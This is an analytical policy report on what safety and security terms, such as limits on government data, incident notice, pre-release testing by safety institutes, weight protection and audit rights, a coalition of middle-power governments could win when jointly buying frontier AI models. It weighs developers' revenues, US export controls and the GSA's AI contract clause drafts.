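# Safety and security terms that a coalition of government AI buyers could realistically demand

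## Who would buy, who would sell, and what a pooled contract can require

In joint procurement, several public bodies negotiate one purchase together. Governments use it mostly to get a lower price, but buyers placing a large order can also secure conditions that a small buyer could not win alone. A group of governments could use it to buy frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. They would negotiate a pooled contract, a single set of purchase terms that all of them use, which could include safety and security requirements as well as price. The seller would be the developer, the company that trains the model, or a firm that sells the model on the developer's behalf.

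### Possible members

The coalition's most likely members are the UK, EU member states, Canada, Japan, Australia and South Korea. Writers on the subject often call them middle powers, meaning countries that have large economies and research talent but lack an AI industry comparable to that of the United States or China. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that such countries increasingly see the need to cooperate and that the UK should help them do it.

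Proposals differ on which countries should start the coalition. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a 2026 commentary from a British defence think tank, starts with the UK and Canada, which would share procurement, standards and verification and later admit allies in Europe and Asia. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) starts with Europe, Japan and South Korea, with Canada, India, the UK and Australia joining over time. The Brookings plan mainly concerns robotics and industrial systems, and its members would open their tenders to one another's suppliers to build up an industry. A coalition seeking safety terms from American developers has a different purpose and might suit different members.

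These countries do not yet act as a bloc. On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release, by outside experts with enough access to judge the risks. Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and the Netherlands signed (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The UK, France and Japan, three of the most likely buyers, did not, and neither did the United States. The statement was non-binding and involved no purchase, so signing would have required little of them. Their absence does not necessarily mean they oppose testing. The British prime minister said the same week that he wanted to broker his own global AI agreement.

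Whether to include the United States is a harder question, because it is home to most frontier developers and can restrict what they give to foreigners. According to Brookings, a US export-control directive in June 2026 required Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for all users until the government lifted the controls. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) recounts that less than two weeks before the order, the company had announced that it was extending Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. The EU had to rely on negotiated access to models such as Mythos, according to *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Euronews, July 2026). *The EU got access to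 Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (Euronews, September 2026) reported that it had gained access.

So a coalition without the United States could buy only what Washington lets developers sell. Washington might also object to the coalition itself. Japan, South Korea and the EU have all signed Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains. Brookings cites a draft State Department letter, obtained by Reuters, that tells recipients Pax Silica cannot be combined with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own." Nobody outside the department knows whether it will send the letter, and the apparent target is a Chinese organisation, but the wording is broad enough to cover a buyers' club. A coalition that included the United States would avoid this problem but would have to accept American priorities in its terms. Some developers seem to prefer that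 version. At a G7 lunch in June 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to set AI rules, though nothing binding came of it (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*).

### The sellers

The coalition would buy mainly from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is American. France has Mistral, which Brookings describes as increasingly reliant on Nvidia hardware and on Microsoft for financing and customers. Chinese developers offer models close to the frontier whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone may download and run without the developer. A government could fall back on these models if negotiations fail, but if it only downloads one, it has no contract with the developer and so cannot hold the developer to safety terms.

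Even when a government uses an American model, its contract may not be with the developer. Developers sell directly, but they also sell through the cloud services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and through resellers that already hold government contracts. A ministry that runs its other software on one of these clouds will often find it easiest to add an AI model to the same bill. This route matters a good deal in Europe, where three non-European companies control more than 70% of the cloud market, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*. A cloud provider can promise to keep a ministry's data in a certain place because it runs the machines, but it would need the developer's agreement to promise government testers early access to the next model.

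### Joint purchasing today

As far as public reporting shows, no coalition of national governments buys frontier AI jointly as of early December 2026. The nearest thing is a bill, the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June, which would allow the Commission to buy cloud services, software and AI systems on behalf of member states. *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, by the Belgian law firm Eubelius, explains that the Commission and at least two member states would make an agreement, and other public buyers could then order under the resulting framework agreements, which fix terms in advance for later purchases. The European Parliament's summary of the bill, *Cloud and AI Development Act*, lists helping public buyers to "leverage their buying power" as one of the bill's aims.

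That is close to a pooled contract, but the bill mainly addresses sovereignty, meaning where data sits and which foreign authorities can reach it, rather than safety testing. It also provides for purchases on behalf of EU members, which leaves out the UK, Canada, Japan, Australia and South Korea. To become law, the bill still needs the agreement of both the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states.

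Single governments already pool their own agencies' demand. In October 2026 the General Services Administration, the US government's central purchasing agency, expanded an agreement with Anthropic that gives federal agencies 40% off usage-based prices with no minimum purchase, according to Wilkinson (2026) in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*. A developer will evidently deal with many public buyers on one set of terms when they share a government. Several governments buying together would first have to reconcile their different procurement laws and security rules. Some European countries have agreed to build together instead, through a joint frontier laboratory with initial funding of over €1 billion. The laboratory is expected to start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier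 research lab*.

### Safety institutes and the Network

Buyers who ask for safety need somebody who can judge it. Several governments have set up safety institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced AI models. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Every likely member of a buyers' coalition therefore has some link to the network, although Germany, Spain and the Netherlands are represented only through the EU.

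The Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it took its present name and a narrower mandate. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the new focus as the science of evaluation, meaning how to measure what a model can do and report the result so that others can repeat the test. The American view is more national. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI would use the discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for sound measurement.

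The Network mostly produces shared testing methods. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presented its first best-practice guide around a July meeting in Seoul. The guide covers how to choose benchmarks, keep test settings comparable between laboratories and draw out a model's full ability. Members have also run joint tests, in which several institutes try the same tasks on models already available and compare their results. This work could save a coalition money because Japan, for example, could rely on a British result if both institutes test in the same way.

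However, individual institutes deal with developers themselves, and the Network does not receive unreleased models as a body. AISI evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April 2026, and Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that other governments then wanted to learn from its work. Because the Network has no evident way to receive a model, a pooled contract that promises early access would have to name one or more institutes as recipients and say what the others may see.

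### How a purchase creates a duty

A government acting as a buyer can choose whom to pay and on what terms, but it lacks a regulator's power to command. It has four main tools for making these choices.

A pass/fail condition, which a bidder must meet to be eligible, is the strongest of the four and the easiest to misjudge. The EU bill would sort cloud services into four levels of sovereignty, and member states would decide which public services need which level. At level 3, a foreign provider would qualify only if, among other conditions, authorities in its own country could not use their control over the provider to interrupt the service. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, said that US law makes this level difficult for American companies to reach, Agence Europe reports. She expects most public services to need only levels 1 and 2. A buyer that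 insisted on level 3 for everything could exclude the developers whose models it wanted.

A bidder earns points for meeting a scored criterion but does not have to meet it. The same bill would give "European added value" 15 points out of 120 when public bodies compare bids for innovative cloud and AI services. A bidder with none of those 15 points would still beat a rival with all of them if it led by more than 15 on the other 105. Scoring a safety term this way excludes no bidder, but a developer that dislikes the term can make up the lost points with a better product or a lower price. The points also have no effect if every bidder refuses the term, which is a real possibility when only three or four companies make models of the required quality.

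What a bidder offers becomes a duty after signature only if a contract clause requires it. The clause also gives the buyer a remedy if the bidder breaks it, such as a reduced payment or a right to end the contract. Open Contracting Partnership's *Is your government ready to buy AI?* (2026) warns that many risks of AI emerge only while a contract is running, and advises governments to settle their policies on data use long before any tender. Members of a coalition would therefore need to agree on a common policy first.

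When a coalition buys through a cloud provider or reseller, a flow-down clause can require that contractor to impose a term on its own suppliers, including the developer. This works only if the developer accepts the term, and a small reseller has little leverage over a company many times its size. For the more demanding terms, a coalition would do better to have the developer sign an undertaking directly with the coalition.

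Trade law limits all four, because the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement and the EU's own rules restrict discrimination against some foreign suppliers. Brookings argues for fully using the security exceptions, while basing conditions on security, performance and reciprocity instead of nationality alone. Safety terms fit that advice fairly well, since a coalition can make the same demands of American, French and Korean bidders.

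### Terms that reach one contract and terms that reach the whole company

A contract-only term changes only the service that the developer sells to the coalition. For example, the British government has confirmed that its agreement with Google bars the company from training its AI models on government data, according to Forrester's *Government Technology Procurement Enters A New Era Of Strategic Transformation*. Google can comply by handling one customer's data differently, without changing the service its other customers receive.

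A company-wide term changes how the developer treats a model everywhere. A promise to let government testers examine each frontier model before any release is company-wide, because the same release serves every customer. Suppose, with invented figures, that the coalition accounts for 2% of a developer's revenue and the tests delay a launch by two weeks. The delay also holds up sales to the customers who provide the other 98%. The coalition is then asking for something much larger than its own order, so what that order is worth to the developer becomes decisive. Drafting can move a term from one kind to the other. For example, a duty to report every serious incident at the company becomes contract-only if it is limited to incidents that affect the coalition's own service.

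### Three questions for five terms

Each term has to pass three tests: developers must be willing to accept it, the coalition must be able to verify it, and it must not make private customers more attractive. Developers are more likely to accept a term if they already do something similar for another customer or under some law. Testers waiting for early access will notice a missed deadline, but a ministry cannot see from outside whether a developer trained a model on its documents. A bank or a retailer may pay the same price and ask for less, and a developer short of computing power can choose whom to serve first. The tests can conflict, because promises that nobody can check are often the easiest to obtain.

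The five candidate terms, in the expected order from easiest to hardest to obtain, are these:

- **Limits on the use of government data:** the developer may not train its models on what officials type or upload, or use that material for anything beyond providing the service.
- **Notice of incidents:** the developer must tell the coalition within a fixed time about serious failures of safety or security.
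- **Pre-deployment access:** the developer must let one or more safety institutes test a new frontier model before its release.
- **Protection of model weights:** the developer must guard the weights against theft to an agreed standard.
- **Audit rights:** the coalition, or an auditor it trusts, may inspect the developer's records and systems to check that the company has kept its other promises.

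## How much the coalition's business is worth to a developer

A coalition should estimate its bargaining power before drafting terms, because a developer that would earn little from the contract has little reason to accept expensive conditions. It should first compare the size of its order with the developer's other sales. It then has to consider what else it can offer, what it could buy instead, and whether the developer's home government would allow the sale.

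### What the developers earn

Anthropic is the easiest developer to measure because it had to publish its accounts before going public in November 2026. It took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter, or about $184 million a day. Revenue had been $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and only $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile written for investors, puts annualized sales at $80 billion by the end of October. The share sale raised $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*).

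User numbers give a rough sense of how much a coalition would add to OpenAI's business. Sacra counts more than 1 billion people using ChatGPT each week in August 2026. A very large coalition, with five million officials, would add at most 0.5% to that.

Individual customers' spending is a better guide than totals to how a sales department would treat the coalition. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about 250 customers each spent more than $10 million with Anthropic over twelve months, and more than 1,900 spent over $1 million. Sacra reports that the five largest accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, which works out to an average of roughly $1.7 billion each.

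Suppose, for illustration, that ten governments would each spend $100 million a year. Separately, each would be one of those 250 or so large accounts. Together they would spend $1 billion. All the customers above $100,000 spent a total of $26.1 billion over twelve months, so at most 26 of them can have spent $1 billion each. Pooling would therefore move the governments from the middle of the list to near the top.

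A billion dollars from the coalition would still be only about 1.5% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. It would lose more revenue by fully enforcing its existing rules than by losing the coalition.

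Published customer figures group buyers by size, not type, so the share of business that comes from governments has to be inferred. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the US president ordered federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's models. The company's revenue still grew by 144% in the following quarter, so direct sales to the federal government are unlikely to have been a large part of its business.

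### What governments pay

US federal contracts for AI have grown significantly, according to Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*. But national totals are a poor guide to a developer's income because they tend to include consulting, hardware and weapons programmes as well as access to models. Individual contracts are more informative. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That ceiling was large for a government purchase of AI models, but it equals a little over one day of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

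Developers have also sold to the US government for almost nothing. The General Services Administration announced in August 2025 that federal agencies could have ChatGPT or Claude for $1, and Google followed with Gemini at 47 cents per agency. Those prices don't cover any developer's costs, so the companies presumably wanted officials to get used to their products, along with the security approvals and reputation that come with a government customer. By October 2026 Anthropic was offering the same agencies 40% off its usage prices, which looks more like the usual move from a free trial to a paid account.

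These prices show that a developer will accept a loss on a contract if it gets something else of value, which is encouraging for a coalition. But the customer was the developers' own government, which can regulate them, ban them or restrict their exports. Developers may not accept as large a loss to win Canada or Australia as a customer.

The coalition can estimate the value of its order from the number of users. Sacra reports that Anthropic's self-service enterprise plan starts at $20 per person per month, plus usage charges. If the members bought 2 million seats at that price (an invented figure, about four times the 470,000 Deloitte employees who have access to Claude), the seats would cost $480 million a year. Usage charges of $520 million, also an invented figure, would bring the total to the $1 billion used above.

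### A rule for predicting acceptance

A developer has a financial reason to sign when

P + B > C + D

where every quantity covers one year:

- P is the profit on the contract.
- B is the value of other benefits, such as reputation, influence over technical standards, and goodwill when governments decide on regulation or data centres.
- C is the cost of complying, including staff, lawyers and secure test accounts.
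- D is what the developer loses on sales because a term delays them.

A developer's profit on a contract is much smaller than the contract's price. Nolan reports that Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes staff share awards and charitable donations, was 15% in the third quarter. At that margin, a $1 billion contract would earn $150 million. This probably understates the profit from one additional contract, because the average margin includes research costs that the company would pay anyway. Sacra calculates that revenue was 1.72 times spending on computing and infrastructure. If that spending were the only extra cost of serving the coalition, the profit would be about $420 million. A negotiator could reasonably use both figures.

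A discount comes out of the same profit that has to pay for safety terms. If the coalition won the 40% usage discount that US agencies get, it would save $208 million a year in this example. That would eliminate the developer's profit on the lower estimate and halve it on the higher one. A finance ministry that judges a pooled contract by its discount is therefore working against colleagues who want test access, so the members should decide which they want more before they meet a bidder.

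### A 30-day wait, for one customer and for everyone

Suppose the coalition wants government testers to have 30 days with each new model before officials use it. The term could let the developer release the model to everyone else on its normal date while the coalition's officials keep using the previous model for another 30 days. Or it could require the developer to withhold the model from everyone except the testers until the 30 days are over.

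The table compares them for Anthropic, using revenue figures from the third quarter of 2026. The other numbers are invented: a $1 billion contract, three major releases a year, compliance costs of $20 million, and a new model that raises customers' spending by 20% as soon as they get it.

| | Only the coalition waits | The whole world waits |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 30 days from the customers who wait | $82 million | $5.5 billion |
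| Sales lost per release (20%) | $16 million | $1.1 billion |
| Sales lost per year (D) | $49 million | $3.3 billion |
| Compliance cost (C) | $20 million | $20 million |
| Contract profit (P) | $150 million | $150 million |
| Result before other benefits | gain of $81 million | loss of $3.2 billion |

The contract-only version passes the rule even if B is zero. The company-wide version fails by a wide margin, and would fail even if the whole $1 billion were profit. After compliance costs, the contract's profit would pay for about one day of worldwide delay per release, or between three and four days on the higher profit estimate.

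The 20% figure matters a lot, and nobody outside the company knows the true value. On the lower profit estimate, the worldwide wait would pay for itself only if the true value were below 0.8%. Anthropic's growth rate gives a rough ceiling on the loss. Its revenue rose 47% between the second and third quarters. If new models caused all of that growth and the wait delayed all of it by 30 days, revenue would be about 12% lower than otherwise, or about $8 billion a year at third-quarter sales. The $3.3 billion in the table is well below that ceiling.

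The table also counts lost sales as lost profit. Anthropic could save some money during a delay, for example by renting fewer computers at short notice. But it has already committed to pay $69.8 billion over the twelve months from September 2026, according to Sacra, mostly for computing, and it owes that money regardless of its sales. Even if the developer lost only a 15% margin on the delayed sales, the worldwide wait would cost it about $500 million a year, more than three times the contract's profit at the same margin.

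How quickly a delay reduces sales depends on how customers pay. Subscribers who pay $20 a month will mostly keep paying while they wait for a new model. But 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months came from usage charges, and usage can change overnight. Sacra also notes that many companies use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them whenever a release changes which model is better at a task. If only one developer delays a release, it could lose that work to a rival.

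The same release delay would cost each developer less if all of them accepted it, because customers would have fewer alternatives and much of the revenue would arrive late instead of being lost. A coalition could partly achieve this by buying from several developers on identical terms, but a developer that declined to bid could still release early and win customers who didn't want to wait.

The estimate should count only the days that the term adds. Developers test their own models before release, and government testers can often work at the same time. If the company's checks would have filled 25 of the 30 days, the term delays the release by five days and the annual loss in the example falls to about $550 million. That is still more than the contract earns, but it is small enough for other benefits to make up the difference.

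### Benefits beyond the contract

Anthropic's loss of the US government's goodwill provides some evidence of what that goodwill is worth. The company has said it could lose billions of dollars because of what it calls a campaign of retaliation by the government, according to MLex's *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says*. Federal contracts alone are unlikely to explain a sum that large. In its prospectus, the company warned that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases, buy nothing, or ask for extra protection in their contracts, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

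Government use should also help a developer win some private customers. A bank that is unsure about a model may be reassured if ten governments have tested it and use it. Nobody has measured this effect, so a coalition that valued it at several hundred million dollars a year would be guessing. The benefit is probably smaller than the damage from a public fight with a superpower, and it would be greater for a newcomer than for a company whose products banks already know.

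Help with data centres may be worth more to a developer than the profit on the contract. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion on purchases and leases over roughly two decades, nearly all of it for computing, and it needs enough sites and electricity for that computing. In the third quarter it also spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term deals, which it says cost significantly more than long-term ones. Suppose that faster planning permission and grid connections in coalition countries allowed it to replace a tenth of that short-term computing at two-thirds of the price (both figures are invented). At that rate of spending, it would save about $670 million a year, more than four times the lower estimate of the contract's profit.

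*'Middle Power Leverage' is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (Caffarra, 2026) describes one such proposal already circulating in Europe, under which European countries would offer American cloud companies energy and permits in exchange for guaranteed access to frontier models. Caffarra thinks its supporters would concede almost anything for that access. Procurement officials also do not control power grids or planning law, so ministers would have to negotiate the exchange separately. Because data centres are slow to build, the developer would see the benefit only years after accepting the term.

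Governments can offer developers influence over standards at a lower cost. A developer that helps the coalition design a test procedure can make sure the procedure suits its models and that it has to prepare for one set of tests instead of ten. The coalition should be careful, because a developer would value this influence most if it could use it to weaken the test.

Some developers may also accept a term that loses them money. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally chooses a majority of the board, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, so outside shareholders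 could not easily stop the company from agreeing to a costly safety term. However, these arrangements do not oblige the company to agree, so a coalition should not count on it doing so.

### What the coalition could buy instead

A buyer's bargaining power also depends on its alternatives if the talks fail, and the most obvious alternative to one developer is another. Developers already compete on price. Anthropic lost about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters to price cuts and contractual discounts, according to Nolan's account of the amended filing. The coalition could try to use this competition to improve safety by offering the larger part of its order to whichever company accepted the most terms.

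This should work well for terms that cost little. It probably would not work for a worldwide delay, because the costs in the table are similar for any developer with large private sales, and each would rather lose the bid. A smaller company has less revenue to delay and might accept more. Mistral is the natural European candidate, but the coalition would have to be satisfied with its models.

Open-weight models, which anyone may download, are the other alternative. Caffarra notes that they have significantly narrowed the gap with the best American models and that users in Europe and the United States have begun to adopt them widely. Many of the strongest are Chinese. Sacra, for example, counts Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July 2026, among Anthropic's competitors for large, multi-step tasks. Governments that distrust Chinese software would therefore have fewer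 models to choose from.

Governments can use a Chinese model without sending any data to China. According to Sacra, American hosting companies such as Fireworks offer Kimi K3 on machines in the United States and keep no customer data. A government could also run the model on its own machines. Either option deals with the risk that data leaks to the model's maker, but the model itself could still have hidden faults.

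How well a substitute model would serve the coalition depends on the work. A ministry that wants letters summarised or forms translated would barely notice if its model were somewhat behind the best. A national cyber-defence agency might notice a lot, because attackers may already be using the better model. The coalition can therefore threaten with some credibility to move its routine work elsewhere, and that work may well account for most of its seats. It would find it much harder to give up the advanced models that its security agencies want, for which safety terms matter most.

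If the coalition carried out its threat and switched to a downloaded model, it would give up everything it was negotiating for, because a downloaded model comes without early access, notice of incidents or audits. Developers will understand this, but the threat is still useful because carrying it out would save the coalition money, and a negotiator can truthfully say that the finance ministries would be content.

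Building their own model would take governments longer than buying access to one. The initial funding of the planned joint European laboratory roughly equals Anthropic's weekly revenue. The laboratory may strengthen the coalition's position in later rounds of negotiation, but it will not affect a contract that governments negotiate now.

### The home government's veto

Even if a developer wants to sign, its government may prevent it from delivering. When the US government cut off foreign users of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026, no customer had broken a contract and Anthropic had not decided to stop serving them. The government also held back OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, before lifting the restrictions on both companies, as Winter-Levy recounts. A coalition that had signed with two American developers as a precaution might therefore have had to wait for both.

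The US government lifted the order, but Anthropic told investors that similar actions could happen again, according to Business Standard. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) during the standoff, expected the two sides to settle within days and quarrel again six weeks later. He also thought that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear that a similar order would cost it billions in revenue, and that foreign customers might switch to domestic suppliers. He said that China has such suppliers but Europe has no real equivalent.

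The shutdown under the June order hit American businesses along with everyone else, which presumably increased the pressure to lift the order and may have helped foreign users. If developers learn to check nationality, a future order would fall on foreigners alone, and the US government would find it easier to keep in place. A coalition that asks for its own separate service, perhaps for good data protection reasons, would make itself easier to disconnect.

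The veto also changes the acceptance rule, because a developer has to consider whether a term would annoy its own government, whose goodwill is worth far more to it than the coalition's contract. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a serious dispute with Washington would cost the company $2 billion, and that sharing an unreleased model with foreign testers makes such a dispute 5 percentage points more likely. The expected cost is $100 million a year. On the lower profit estimate, this would turn the $81 million gain from the contract-only wait into a loss of $19 million, so the developer could reject a term that would otherwise be profitable.

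The coalition could respond in two obvious ways. It could ask the US government for consent before approaching developers, which would lower the risk to them but give the government a say in the terms. Or it could include CAISI, the American safety institute, among the testers, so that a developer would not be showing foreigners anything its own government had not seen. Neither would bind a future administration or stop the current one from changing its mind.

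### Whether middle powers can build leverage

Since the contract alone gives a coalition little leverage, several writers have looked for other sources of it. Winter-Levy argues that the right strategy depends on how fast AI advances and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheaper alternatives. If progress is slow and the gap is small, a country loses little by using the second-best model. If progress is fast and the gap is large, the United States has the means and the motive to ration access. A country would then want to control something the AI industry needs, so that the US government would hesitate to cut that country off. Winter-Levy considers such chokepoints valuable in almost every scenario, and most valuable in the dangerous ones.

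Some likely members of the coalition are home to companies that AI developers depend on. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and South Korean firms make much of the memory that AI computers use. Brookings argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities alone, but that together they can preserve some freedom of choice. Winter-Levy expects that, if access becomes rationed, allies may lobby for tiers that favour government agencies. A coalition with an existing contract would then be well placed to get priority.

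Caffarra thinks that the search for leverage makes matters worse. She criticizes the proposal that America should supply the models and Europe the factories, with a contract to divide the gains. She argues that bargaining power comes from having alternatives. Once a factory has connected a model to its designs, prices, correspondence and customer records, it can no longer switch suppliers, and the supplier can take most of the gains whatever the contract says. In her view, contracts are almost never enforceable in the long run. She points to the European businesses that built on American search engines and app stores in the belief that each side needed the other.

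Her argument about lock-in is strong, and it applies to ministries as well as factories, though not equally. An AI agent that works through tax files and handles the quirks of a forty-year-old database is harder to replace than an office assistant that drafts emails, and governments are likely to buy more of the first kind. If she is right, the coalition's bargaining power is greatest before members sign the first contract and shrinks with every system they connect. Members should then ask for the most demanding terms at the start, instead of hoping to add them once the developer values the relationship.

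The claim about contracts goes too far. Buyers routinely enforce terms without going to court, by withholding payment or declining to renew. A developer that must show each new model to testers before the coalition pays for it has a reason to comply every time, however old the contract is. But this works only while the coalition could plausibly stop paying, so her point about outside options still applies. Keeping a fifth of the work on a second developer's model, or on an open-weight one, would be less convenient and require more training, but officials would already know how to switch.

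Caffarra and Winter-Levy are partly discussing different opponents. A second supplier gives the coalition power over a developer but not over Washington, which can stop several American suppliers at once. Chipmaking machines and memory give it some power over Washington, but they are poorly suited to winning a clause in a software contract. The Netherlands would not plausibly halt ASML's exports because a company had given British testers two weeks instead of four. These chokepoints are more useful for keeping the supply of models open. The coalition will have to win individual terms mostly by making them easy for the developer to accept.

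## Limits on what developers may do with government data

Developers are more likely to accept a ban on training models with government data than any of the other four terms, because they already offer business customers a similar one. The ban costs them little and doesn't delay any releases. But a data clause also has to specify how long the developer keeps the data it receives, where it keeps it and who may read it. Those terms are harder to settle, partly because developers store customers' prompts to detect misuse of their models.

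### What the clause has to cover

Limits on training should start with prompts and uploaded files. A model can memorise parts of its training text and repeat them to other users, so a draft budget in a training set could in principle reach a journalist or a foreign embassy. The model's answers need the same protection, because a summary of a cabinet paper is about as sensitive as the paper itself.

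Usage records are easier to overlook than prompts. Suppose a trade ministry's use of a model triples in the two weeks before a negotiation, and most of the traffic comes from the team that handles steel. Someone who saw only the times and account names would learn something about the government's plans.

A government can also have a model fine-tuned, which means training it further on the government's own documents to suit its work. The fine-tuned model may have memorised those documents, so the developer should not offer it to anyone else. Owning the model is of limited use to the government because it usually runs only on top of the developer's own weights. When the contract ends, the government can have it deleted but cannot take it to another supplier. The government should therefore keep the examples and instructions used to fine-tune it, so that another company could repeat the work.

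A coalition could start from these rules:

| | Training and reuse | Retention | Place of storage | End of the contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and files | No training | 30 days, or none for sensitive work | Agreed countries | Delete, including backups |
| Outputs | No training | Same as prompts | Agreed countries | Export to the government, then delete |
| Usage records | Billing, security and running the service only | As long as those purposes require | Agreed countries, except billing totals | Delete everything except invoices |
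| Customised models | No use for other customers | Length of the contract | Agreed data centres | Export the training examples, then delete the model |

Where data is stored matters less than many buyers assume. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can demand data that an American company controls, even if the company stores it in Frankfurt or London. Encrypting the stored data with keys that only the buying government holds would help, but the model still has to process readable text.

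### What developers already promise

OpenAI stopped training by default on data sent through its API in March 2023. Anthropic's and Google's business terms also rule out training on a customer's content unless the customer agrees. The training ban in Britain's agreement with Google therefore gives the government roughly the same protection as a business customer, such as a bank, would get. A developer loses no training data by accepting the ban, because it could not have used a business customer's data anyway.

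Retention terms vary more. In 2025 OpenAI ordinarily kept business prompts for up to 30 days to look for misuse, and approved customers could ask it to keep nothing. Anthropic also normally deleted business prompts within 30 days, but if its safety systems flagged a prompt, it could keep the text for up to two years and the systems' scores for up to seven. Developers revise these terms often, so a drafter should work from the current versions and write the important numbers into the contract.

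Suppose that local storage, deletion and access logs cost the developer $10 million a year, an invented figure. That would be 1% of the $1 billion contract in the earlier example and about 7% of the lower estimate of its profit, so the developer would still have a good reason to sign.

Officials' use of personal accounts leaves a bigger gap in data protection than anything in the business terms. The same companies have trained on conversations from consumer accounts unless the user opted out, and a pooled contract does not cover an official who pastes a memo into a personal chatbot account. Giving officials a decent approved tool may protect more data than adding more contract terms.

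### The GSA clause from draft to final text

The best evidence on how companies react to broader data terms comes from the US General Services Administration (GSA). In 2026 it published two drafts of a standard clause, 552.239-7001, and took comments on each. The final text took effect on 19 October.

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), let contractors use government data only to perform and support the contract, or for purposes that an official had approved in writing. They could not use it to train or improve any model, or to inform their marketing, strategy or other business decisions. They had to separate it from other customers' data and keep it on agreed premises or services. Whenever a person viewed the data, the contractor had to log and justify the access, and the government could see the log. At the end of the contract, contractors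 had to delete all the data, including backups, and certify the deletion in writing.

Little of this was new policy. The training ban matched an April 2025 memo from the White House budget office, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* points out.

The draft also went well beyond data, giving the government an irrevocable licence to use the AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" during the contract and barring the system from refusing requests because of the company's own discretionary policies. The wording echoed a demand the Pentagon had recently made of Anthropic, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. The law firm Ward & Berry objected in *Navigating the GSA’s Proposed AI Procurement Clause* that developers build safety mechanisms into a model during training, which makes the mechanisms difficult to separate or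 disable cleanly. But the draft exempted contractors from having to retrain a model or alter its weights, so the rule would mostly have affected the filters around a model and the developer's power to cut off a user. Those are the parts a developer can most easily change for one customer.

The draft also banned foreign AI, down to individual components, and claimed government ownership of any feedback officials gave about the product. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* warned that such terms might make selling through GSA uneconomic for companies that earn only a small share of their revenue from the federal government. If the leading companies left, the government would have to buy from less capable ones. A coalition would also be a small customer, so it should take that warning seriously.

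GSA published a much-revised draft on 17 June, which *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares with the first. GSA dropped the lawful-purpose licence and the ban on refusals, and limited the government's use of a system to the purposes of the contract. It told contractors to "maximize" their use of models under American control instead of banning foreign AI. It kept the training ban, the limits on human access and the deletion duty. The contractors' group PSC (2026) welcomed the narrower licence and the softer approach to foreign ownership. Contractors also gained protection for trade secrets and a chance to fix a breach before losing the contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

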